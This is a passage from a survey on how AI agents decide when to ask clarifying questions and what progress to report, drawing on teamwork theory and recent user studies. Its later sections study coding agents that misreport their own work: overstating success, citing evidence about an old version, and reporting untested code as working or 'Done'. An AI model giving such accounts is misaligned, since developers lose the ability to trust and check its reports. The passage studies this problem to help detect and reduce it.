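CLARITI succeeded on only three more issues than GPT-5, so their success rates are about equal, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About a quarter of its questions were about error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

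Rewarding answerable questions during training was essential. Without that part of the reward, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Both CLARITI and GPT-5 could still improve a lot, because only about 37% of each one's questions asked for information that was in the full issue but missing from the shortened one.

*CONTRA* (2026) takes a similar approach but doesn't rely on the model's initial tendency to ask. It searches widely for decisions that would change how the code behaves, then removes any questions about them that the requirements already answer. With the same underlying model, it was better at identifying necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands.

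### Looking up the answer or guessing it

An agent may not need to ask the user a question if it can find the answer itself, as it can for many coding questions. Sonnet 4 could usually find the faulty file by reading the code, so asking the user for it would have wasted their time. As agents get better at searching, they need to ask fewer questions.

An AI cannot look up a fact that only a person knows. Tang and colleagues' planning tasks depend on such facts, for instance that one driver must return by 10:00 today. The four models planned well when they had all the facts, producing unworkable first plans for 5% to 28% of the tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, the failure rate rose to between 58% and 98% because they were poor at finding out what they needed to know.

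Deep research agents, which search the web and write long, cited reports, show what happens when an agent searches instead of asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 176 cases in which researchers had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory report. The original questions most often lacked limits on scope, such as a place or period. Many also lacked the right technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents.

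On the vaguest versions, scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test, while the citations remained about as accurate. In one example, the full question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the sources would have found them sound, although the report answered a different question.

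Removing a detail did not always lower an agent's score. One agent received a perfect score on a question about a skin disease both with and without the word "moderate-to-severe", because its answer covered severe cases anyway. On average, though, the agents did not guess well. With less information from the user, they searched more widely and based their search terms more on what the models had learned in training.

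The agents asked for clarification in 0% to 18% of runs. The highest rate came from GPT-5.4 on the vaguest questions, and the other two agents hardly ever asked. Usually the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Sometimes they stated an assumption and carried on, which lets the reader see what the agent guessed. In three of four comparisons, however, these runs lost more quality than runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, as Wen and colleagues suggest. But the result does mean that a stated assumption can't replace an answer from the user.

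### The burden on people and the limits of simulated users

Questions also interrupt people, and an agent that asks about everything can take more effort to manage than the task itself. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations with an agent. They judged the questions more burdensome in the conversation that had more of them about 91% of the time. When both conversations had the same number, the annotators' judgments depended on the questions' value and showed no relation to their length. The annotators were only reading the conversations, though, and people interrupted during their own work may react more strongly.

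People do not seem to mind a question that serves a purpose. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarification questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the response. But they did not trust the assistant significantly more or rate its responses significantly more useful (5.6 with questions, 5.4 without), so feeling understood is weak evidence that the questions improved the work.

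An agent can also reduce the burden of its questions by remembering the answers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that stores settled answers as standing preferences, so it doesn't ask the same thing twice. A 2-minute question that settles ten later tasks averages only 12 seconds per task.

Most experiments on asking leave this burden out because a language model plays the user. The simulated user replies at once, never gets annoyed, and has the full description at hand. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which coding agents question a simulated client, even has another model check each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it, which doesn't happen with a real client.

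Tang and colleagues compared people with simulated users by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If a developer's answers were equally incomplete, the question about the login page would still be worth asking at 70% confidence, because it would take 2 minutes and save an average of 3.4 (0.57 × 6). But the break-even confidence would fall from 90% to about 82%, so the agent should ask somewhat less often.

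Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it does with people. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% with the simulated user. After corrections, the figures were 8% and 6%. The measured benefit of asking can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the simulated user behaves and when researchers score the result.

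### How often coding agents stop to ask

At least one widely used agent now asks for clarification fairly often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic JS, a software vendor that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and the person interrupted it in 7.1%.

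This is a clear change from the older models in Ambig-SWE, which hardly ever asked without instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also lead it to ask more often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that developers rarely specify a task in full at the start and refine it as they go, so Claude has many occasions to ask.

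Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was explicitly about a vague request, although some of the stops to offer a choice between approaches probably arose from one too. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, stop at the wrong moments, or fail to stop when it should. People most often interrupted Claude Code to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), and a well-chosen question could have brought out some of that context earlier.

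## Deciding what progress to report, and when

An agent asks clarification questions to get information from the person, and reports progress to give the person information. In the kitchen, the agent says "I've chopped 3" to tell the player that the order is finished. It could instead announce each tomato as it chops it, or say nothing and let the player look at the counter. The best choice depends on what the player already knows and needs to know, and on how much attention a message takes.

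### Why partners owe each other reports

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, ask what separates acting together from acting at the same time. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate through signs and rules.

An earlier paper, *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), examines what holds a convoy together when one driver leads another home until the follower knows the way. If each driver intends only to do their part as long as the other does, a leader who realises that they don't know where the follower lives has to give up the goal, and nothing stops them from speeding away. A follower who recognises the neighbourhood can likewise pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the convoy can break up because each driver knows that it could. The follower may see the leader turn and wrongly conclude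 that the leader is lost, or the leader may see the follower stop with engine trouble, assume that they know the way, and drive on.

Levesque and colleagues' solution is to build a duty to report into the commitment itself. Two partners are jointly committed to a goal if they both believe that it is not yet achieved, both want it, and know this about each other. Until they share a belief about how the matter has ended, each must also keep what the theory calls a weak goal, which takes one of three forms:

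| What a partner privately believes | What the partner must aim for |
|---|---|
| The goal is still open | To achieve it |
| The goal has been achieved | To make this known to both |
| The goal can never be achieved | To make this known to both |

The partners may also drop a goal once they both believe that the reason for it no longer holds. In later versions of the theory, a partner who privately discovers this has to make it known too.

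A partner who finds out that the work is over must therefore make sure the other knows. Levesque and colleagues compare this to a contract, which requires each side to do the work and be prepared to show the other that it is done. In the kitchen, the agent should tell the player when it has chopped the third tomato, when the tomatoes run out, and when the soup order expires. Likewise, a player who no longer wants the tomatoes should tell the agent. Neither has to say anything if both can see what has happened and each knows that the other can see it too.

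The theory assumes that partners can always reach a shared belief, and it doesn't account for the burden of the messages this takes. It also covers only how a goal ends. An agent that has chopped two of three tomatoes has nothing to report unless the pair treats each tomato as a separate goal, in which case it has to report three times.

### When a message is worth sending

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) also took into account the drawbacks of sending a message. It describes STEAM, a system that coordinated teams of software agents, including simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. Before STEAM, programmers had written the pilots' messages for each situation by hand, and the teams failed whenever something unplanned happened. In one exercise, the commander left a battle and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside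 and the company waited indefinitely for its message. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who planned a long detour around it.

STEAM replaced most of these special rules with the duty from joint intention theory. Each pilot program keeps a private record of what it has observed and a separate record of what the team is supposed to know. If something in the private record means that a shared task has ended, and the team record does not contain it, the program considers sending a message. It sends one only if

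τ × Cmt > Cc

Here τ is the probability that the teammates do not already know, Cmt is the cost of the miscoordination that would follow, and Cc is the cost of the message. The rule comes from comparing the average payoffs of sending the message and staying silent. If the team gains B by ending the task together, sending the message yields B − Cc. Staying silent yields B when the teammates already know and B − Cmt when they don't, which averages B − τ × Cmt. The rule for asking a question has the same form, but it uses the probability that the agent itself doesn't know.

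Suppose a kitchen report takes one second of the player's attention, and a player who doesn't know that the tomatoes are ready wastes five seconds. If the player is watching the chopping board, τ might be 0.1. The expected loss from silence is half a second, so the agent should say nothing. If the player is at the other end of the kitchen and τ is 0.8, the expected loss is four seconds, so the agent should speak. Tambe's pilots behaved similarly. They reported passing a landmark on the route in poor visibility, but not in clear weather, because everyone could see it and little depended on it. They reported enemy tanks even in clear weather, because a teammate who had missed one would be in serious danger.

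An agent may also be unsure whether something really ends the task. With δ as the probability that it does, and Cn as the nuisance of a false alarm, the rule becomes

δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

When δ is low and a false alarm would be harmful, STEAM can send a weaker message that warns of a threat without calling off the task. A kitchen agent that sees only two tomatoes left could say "we may run out of tomatoes" and keep chopping.

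STEAM also adds details that the next task requires. A pilot that spots a tank tells the team to stop following the flight plan and includes the tank's position and direction, because the others need this information to avoid it. A scout that reports the end of scouting also reports the enemy's position. By the same reasoning, a kitchen agent whose partner is about to cook should say where it has left the tomatoes.

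Tambe compared this selective team with a cautious team that always sent its messages and a reckless team that sent a message only when withholding it could do serious harm. The cautious team completed its missions but exchanged 10 to 20 times as many messages as the selective team, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could not keep up with real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle. It had withheld a message because the possible harm was only moderate, even though the teammates almost certainly did not know the information. In a transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with just one or two messages, fewer than the selective team, but it went wrong when some helicopters arrived late.

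All the teammates in these tests were programs, and the rule is harder to apply to a person. STEAM's designers set the costs as low, medium or high. STEAM also assumed that whatever one pilot could see, its neighbours could see too, but a person may look at a counter without noticing the tomatoes.

### Keeping track of completion

An agent can report that it has finished a task only if it can tell that it has. This is hard when the command was "one more", because nothing in the kitchen distinguishes the tomato that completes the order from the one before it.

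The Hierarchical Language Agent of Liu and colleagues handles this with a periodic check. After inferring the player's intention, the slow model runs a second kind of prompt containing that intention, the open orders, the state of the kitchen and a list of the agent's recent actions. The software writes repeated actions as a single entry with a count, which shortens the list and makes it easier to compare the number of tomatoes chopped with the number requested. The model then writes a message to the player and judges whether the command is complete. If it is, the software clears the stored intention and the fast model returns to the order list. While no command is outstanding, the slow model still chats with the player but does not run the check.

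One test shows what can happen without this. The player asked for a particular soup at the start of a game and then only chopped ingredients. An order for that soup appeared only once, but a reduced agent with only the fast model kept making it afterwards. When the player gave no command, the same agent served the soups on the order list, so the command evidently kept it from following the orders.

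Liu and colleagues say the agent failed because it didn't confirm that it had completed the command. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic check, because the reduced agent lacked the whole slow model, including the part that interprets commands. It also had a crude substitute for the check, which treated a command as finished once the list of actions reached a set length.

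Another comparison suggests that tracking works better as a separate step. When Liu and colleagues had the slow model interpret the command, chat and judge completion in a single step, the agent passed only half of the quantity commands in their command test. With two steps, it passed all of them and took 13 seconds on average instead of 35.

### Leaving out what the listener knows

Even an agent that tracks its work perfectly has to decide how much to say. People often leave out what a listener can infer, but when a machine leaves something out, the listener might think it overlooked it. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with 114 people who supervised four simulated delivery drones.

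The participants watched a grid of 24 numbers, such as battery levels, altitudes and wind speeds, which changed every 2.25 seconds. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four of the numbers became critical, and the participants had to click on them. No colour or flashing marked the change, so they had to notice the number themselves or understand an alert from a voice assistant. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. Everyone did ten scenes with each kind of briefing.

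For 56 participants, the assistant announced each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") in the order the problems arose. It had a limited amount of speaking time, and once that ran out it could only beep. For the other 58, the assistant had the same limit but chose which problems to announce, when, and in how much detail. It used a version of the speaker's rule that plans several messages ahead. When drone 3's battery was low, it said only "battery low" if the briefing had mentioned that battery, and otherwise named the drone as well.

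| Briefing | Problems caught with selective alerts | Problems caught with full alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 points |
| Covered most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points (not significant) |
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% | 7.3 points |

The people who had been told little gained most, although earlier simulations had predicted that the best-informed listeners would, because they could fill in the most gaps. How the two assistants used their speaking time helps explain the result. The selective assistant announced 94.1% of the problems that the briefing had left out, while the full-alert assistant announced only 38.3%. Participants faced 29.9% of problems with neither a briefing nor an alert under full alerts, compared with 2.9% under selective alerts. The difference was largest for problems late in a scene. By then the full-alert assistant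 had used up its speaking time, so it announced none of 332 late problems, and participants caught 47.3% of them. The selective assistant announced 83.2% of its late problems, and participants caught 89.5%.

People also understood the shortened alerts. Someone going only by the words would have picked a correct number 29.0% of the time, but participants' first clicks were right 92.7% of the time. By the end of a scene, they had found the problem after 95.3% of incomplete alerts and 97.9% of complete ones. Working out the missing part took effort, and people needed 620 milliseconds longer to respond after the end of an incomplete alert than after the end of a complete one. But the incomplete alerts ended more than a second earlier, so people still reached the right number about half a second sooner.

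A short alert could also cover several problems. For example, "Battery low" might apply to two drones. When an alert covered two problems, people caught both 70% of the time. The more problems an alert covered, the more likely people were to miss each one.

Participants rated the selective assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other in 83.8%, and they did not find the task measurably more demanding or frustrating with the selective assistant. However, one participant complained that having to fill in the gaps in partial answers slowed them down when the assistant evidently knew which drone was in trouble.

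The experiment shows that the whole strategy worked, but not that shorter wording was the reason, because the two assistants also differed in the problems they chose and in their timing. An assistant that used full sentences but reserved some time for late, unexpected problems might have achieved much of the same gain. The selective assistant also had the exact contents of each briefing, whereas most agents would have to estimate what a person knows.

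The two groups also remembered about equally well which numbers had become critical when Das and colleagues asked them at the end of each scene. One participant said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Forgetting hardly matters if the only task is to click in time, but a developer who has to continue an agent's work needs to remember what happened.

The alerts also described the drones, and participants could check the alerts against the grid. A report on the agent's own work is often harder to check, and an omission in it is more ambiguous. If an agent that usually mentions its tests leaves them out, the developer can't tell whether they passed as expected or the agent never ran them.

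### What a work report should contain

Bansal and colleagues argue that an agent's report on a finished task should let the user verify whether the goal was achieved, and should disclose side effects, especially surprising ones. In one of their examples, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. A report that said only "Your flight is booked" would be true but would omit the credit card, which the user most needs to know about.

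Coding agents leave a lot out of their reports to users. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) posed 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, meant to cover such things as failed attempts, workarounds and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record of the work recovered 92.7% of the answers, compared with 52.0% for readers who had only the agent's reports. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked, so they generally had the information but did not volunteer it. The gap between the full record and the reports was nearly as large, at 34.8 points, at the end of 30 tasks in which the agent had verifiably fixed the problem.

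A report should not contain everything, so 52% should not be judged against a target of 100%. Much of the missing information may have been useless, and a developer can ask for more. But a developer has no reason to ask about a failed attempt that the agent never mentioned. Reports can also improve without getting longer. When Xu and colleagues had reports rewritten at the same length with access to the full record, readers recovered about eight percentage points more.

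A useful work report can be short if it separates what the agent did, what it checked, what it left undone and what it assumed. For the developer who typed "now do the same for the login page", it might read like this:

| Part | Example | What the developer might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Done | "The login page has the new layout. I also edited a style file that the home page uses." | Look at the home page too |
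| Checked | "The 12 existing login tests pass." | Decide whether those tests are enough |
| Not done | "I did not try the page on a phone." | Try it, or tell the agent to |
| Assumed | "I took 'the same' to mean the layout, not the password checks." | Correct the reading in one reply |

"Done" and "checked" need separate entries because an agent can change a page without checking whether it works. Under joint intention theory, teammates have a duty to make it known when part of a goal has failed, and the entry for unfinished work meets that duty. The entry for assumptions lets the developer catch a misreading before giving another short command that builds on it. All four entries help only if they are true, and a neatly organised report can make a false statement look more credible.

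### Reviewing the work in chat or as a diagram

The form of a report affects what people notice in it. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting finished work to 20 regular users of AI agents. In the chat version, participants saw a checklist of steps, the agent's current activity and its final answer, and they could open the files it produced. The other version added a diagram of the completed work, with a box for each step and lines showing how information passed between them. Participants could open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, and could rerun the step.

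Each participant reviewed two or three of four office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles, and judged whether the agent had completed them successfully. The agent had made a mistake in two of the tasks, and the instructions contained a mistake in the other two.

| Mistake | Judged correctly with chat | Judged correctly with chat and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional place as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
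| Instructions sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Instructions left out a third spreadsheet page | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The diagram helped most when its shape showed the mistake. One participant saw two branches leading to two spreadsheet pages and realised that there should have been a third. The diagram helped least with the fictional location, because the step for checking applicants looked normal and the mistake was in the content. Participants with the diagram could also name more of the agent's main steps (94% compared with 78%) and answered more questions about the process correctly (82% compared with 57%).

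People who compared sources of information, for example by checking the agent's output against the original instructions, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10, and the two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. One participant who missed the fictional location had counted three applications and three spreadsheet entries and assumed that the work was fine. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing them may not explain the whole difference.

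Every task contained a mistake, so a participant who always said the agent had failed would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram also leads people to reject good work. The result is still strong for such a small group, because the participants' better understanding of the steps also supports it.

The participants then had to get a similar task done, either by writing a new prompt or by editing the diagram. They succeeded in 13 of 23 sessions with a prompt and 17 of 23 with the diagram, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nine preferred the diagram, six preferred prompting, and five said it depended on the task. For a small change, a developer might find it easier to edit one box than to explain in a prompt what should stay the same.

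### Updates during long tasks

Tambe's rule works differently when the person is away. A developer who has left an agent to build a website overnight knows almost nothing about its progress, so τ is close to 1 for every step. Whether a message is worth sending then depends almost entirely on what the developer would do with it. Suppose an interruption takes three minutes of the developer's time. Hearing that the agent has finished the third of ten pages isn't worth that time, because it wouldn't change what the developer does. But if the agent needs a password and will be idle for two hours without it, the message is well worth the interruption. If the developer is asleep, the agent can leave a note for the morning and continue with another page.

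Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, give examples of reporting too little and too much. A shopping agent reports too little if it finds that the cheapest store can't deliver until next month but doesn't alert the user while there is still time to choose another. An agent that runs someone's social media accounts reports too much when it sends updates about every draft and schedule change. The user overlooks one of these dozens of updates, which says that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event, and the post causes a backlash. Bansal and colleagues suggest learning from automated trading and partly self-driving cars, where people also have to follow a system that acts faster than they can, and mention real-time updates and summaries as possible solutions.

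An agent can avoid flooding the person with updates by putting routine progress where they can look it up and interrupting only when it needs a response. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, shows a list of steps and the agent's current activity as it works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends a checklist that can change with the plan, a time estimate that includes its uncertainty, such as "approximately 2–5 minutes", and a stop button that also produces a summary of the work so far. In STEAM's terms, a display that people can read when they choose lowers the cost of a message.

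Agents are not very reliable at providing such updates themselves. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares agents' reports during a task with their reports at the end, and finds that six of seven systems were significantly less reliable during the work, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The system with the largest gap met the reporting requirements 97.4% of the time when the task was finished, but only 8.2% of the time before that. Good final reports are therefore weak evidence that an agent's progress updates can be trusted.

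Some newer tools get the information from the agent's logs instead. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. The dashboard refreshes about every 2.5 seconds and sorts tasks into done, running and next. A separate language model reads the logs and looks for long inactivity, errors and questions to the developer. Any of these makes the task's card glow and blink, with a one-line explanation. When an agent reports it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to verify the result before moving the task to "Done".

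With more projects, even a short update from each becomes a lot to read. Ye et al. (2026), in *Project Progress Desk*, built an overview for about three dozen projects because, after a few days away, they found it hard to recall how far each had got and which agents were waiting for an answer. The overview groups the work of different agents under each project's goal and shows overall progress beside the decisions the user still has to make. The progress figure, 58.4% in one example, is a weighted total of the project's parts, so it depends on the weight given to each part as well as on how much the agents have done.

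## Whether the agent's reports are true

An agent can do a task well and still describe it wrongly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent added four files to a to-do list that already had six. The files were fine, but the agent reported that the list had grown from 6 items to 14, when the total was 10.

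The reverse also happens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide from November 2026, warns that the model sometimes stops before a long task is finished and closes with a list of what remains. The developer still has unfinished work, but knows where it stands. The same four combinations can occur in the kitchen when the order is for three tomatoes:

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
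| Agent chopped three | "I've chopped 3" | "I've chopped 4" |
| Agent chopped two | "I've chopped 2 and run out" | "I've chopped 3" |

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it. An unsupported claim may be true, but it gives the developer more assurance than the evidence justifies. The term does not imply that the agent meant to deceive.

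### False reports among developers' complaints

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026) covers 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to search the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed nearly half the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

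Agents drew complaints about inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes, almost as often as about misreading what the developer wanted, at 26.95%. The most common complaint, at 38.33%, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. An episode could have more than one label.

In one episode, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place. When the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database had no column for it.

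The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it does not show how many reports are false. The study counts only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned in the conversation. A developer who believes a false report has no reason to object, so the most convincing false reports are missing from the data. The data also omit mistakes that developers fixed without mentioning them.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share of episodes involving false reports grew, so false reports could still have become less frequent per message. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share with false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

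The increase in the share of self-reporting problems was statistically significant across all sessions, but not when the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line. These problems made up 26.66% of command-line episodes and 20.36% of editor episodes, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. The changing mix of tools may therefore explain part of the increase.

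Agents rarely corrected themselves. Across all types of problem, only 9.33% of episodes ended with a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so unprompted.

### False claims in sampled reports

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers had agreed to make public, to estimate how common false claims are without relying on complaints. They selected one report per session where they could and kept 435 that described actual work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if they found evidence against it or a specific point on which it went beyond the records, so a missing test alone was not enough.

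They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The count gives equal weight to a wrong total in a to-do list and a false statement that a repair is live, so 37% is not the share of reports that would have led to serious harm.

The comparison with complaints suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. For another part of their study, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of the self-reporting episodes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. That is about one episode for every five sessions. Yet when they checked just one report from each sampled session, they found an unfaithful claim more than a third of the time.

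Both studies use SWE-chat, so their results are not independent. Its sessions date from January to April 2026 and come from developers who were early adopters working on public projects. Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses for which *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* could identify the model. The 37.24% therefore mostly reflects Claude models from early 2026 and is weaker evidence about other models or private company code.

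### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues used the complaints to study what agents get wrong. They selected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. They classified the 339 claims for which the records were clear enough.

| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The to-do list "grew from 6 to 14" | The original count or output |
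| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A health check of an old version appears as proof that the new one works | Which version the evidence concerns |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place" when half the page is unchanged | Each part of the request |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A tool "doesn't print" a message that it does print | Evidence for the stated rule or cause |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

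An agent can misreport the result of a check that it really ran. One agent ran Biome, a program that looks for mistakes in code, and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". This left one line, which showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print the same line when it has found errors. A later check found a formatting error.

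Misattributed evidence is a real result that belongs to something other than what the agent is reporting on. In one case, an agent uploaded a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on showed an older version, because the old program was still running and the new one had not started.

Overstated success takes three main forms. In the first, the agent leaves out part of the task. For example, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing web domains. The agent changed one form but missed separate controls on the same page that still used text boxes. In the second, the work fails under a condition the agent said it covered. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default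 had no effect.

In the third form, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a software plugin with a simple stand-in for the program it would connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it with the real program.

Faulty explanations can misdirect the next repair. In one case, an expected completion message was missing, and an agent said the tool did not print it during a dry run, a trial that makes no changes. The user then showed dry-run output that included the message, so the agent's claim was wrong and the missing message was still unexplained.

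Overstated success probably makes up a larger share of this set than of all false claims, because a user who tries a new feature soon discovers that it does not work, but may never test a plausible explanation of why something broke. Requiring the agent to admit the problem also favours cases with clear evidence.

### "Done" on the wrong branch

In one of these cases, an agent passed every test it ran but reported a task as finished when it was not. A developer wanted the agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. The proposed changes were on a branch (a separate line of work) in the contributor's fork (a personal copy of the project).

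The agent merged the changes, and 225 tests passed. It then uploaded the result to a new branch in the main project and reported "Done". But the pull request was tied to the branch in the contributor's fork, so the upload did not update it. The tests showed that the merged code behaved as expected, but they could not show whether the agent had uploaded it to the right branch.

The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and tried to upload the work under the expected name, but the pull request did not change. It eventually realised it had been using the main project instead of the fork. It then connected to the fork, uploaded the merged code there, and confirmed that the pull request contained the code and had no conflicts.

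A truthful first report could have said that the 225 tests passed, named the branch that received the code, and added that the agent had not checked the pull request. Better still, the agent could have checked the pull request before reporting. If the developer had believed "Done" and typed "now do the same for the other pull request", the agent could have repeated the mistake.

### The work that follows a false claim

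Yang and colleagues measured what happened after users challenged a claim, following 286 cases until the last substantial activity on the problem.

| Measure | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.80 |

The mean time is more than twice the median because a minority of cases took much longer than the rest. These figures measure the time the agent spent responding and running tools. They exclude the time between the agent's message and the developer's next one, when the developer may be reading, testing or doing something else, so they do not measure the developer's work.

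The false claims caused only some of the extra work. In the pull request case, the agent would have had to upload the code to the fork even if its first report had been accurate. The false report delayed the upload, and the developer had to discover that it was missing.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Leaving out the first objection in each case lowered the figure only to 30.71%. Some of this frustration was surely about the broken software itself, but the comparison cannot show how much.

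### Completion claims in AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new agents from written requests (the Creation tasks) and to raise the scores of existing ones (the Optimization tasks). The researchers then compared each final report with the coding agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received during development.

| | Creation | Optimization | Total |
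|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports asserting completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of the 61 reports, or 15%. Among reports with a claim of completion, the share was 23%. This rate is lower than the 37.24% in Yang and colleagues' sample partly because Wang and colleagues counted only claims that the records contradicted, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence.

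In four of the six Creation cases, the agent reported that code worked when some or all of it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required reports for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 reported that its web research agent was validated and that all citations resolved, but one round earlier the evaluator had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

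The reports were much better than the work they described. Across all 50 Creation runs, the delivered agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new cases. The coding agent had never seen these cases, so a poor score on them did not by itself make its report false. It could truthfully say its program had passed the practice cases and still deliver something nearly useless to the customer.

All 21 reports in which the agent admitted incomplete work or failure were true. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission of a problem deserves more trust than its claim of success.

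A third set of tasks, Editing, had coding agents add features to existing agent products. Wang and colleagues then ran the edited agents and audited what they said about their own work. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced something to test, the edited agent made at least one claim that its logs, files or other records contradicted. One agent said it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the test environment recorded no such change to the local copy, which still lacked a file that existed only on the remote side. Each run included six test cases, and a single contradiction was enough for the run to count, so 13 of 33 is a rate per run, not per report.

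### What Anthropic reports about newer models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% with Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% with Fable 5. Anthropic released the card in June 2026, after the sessions in Yang and colleagues' sample. If the improvement carries over to ordinary use, current Claude models should make fewer false claims than that sample suggests.

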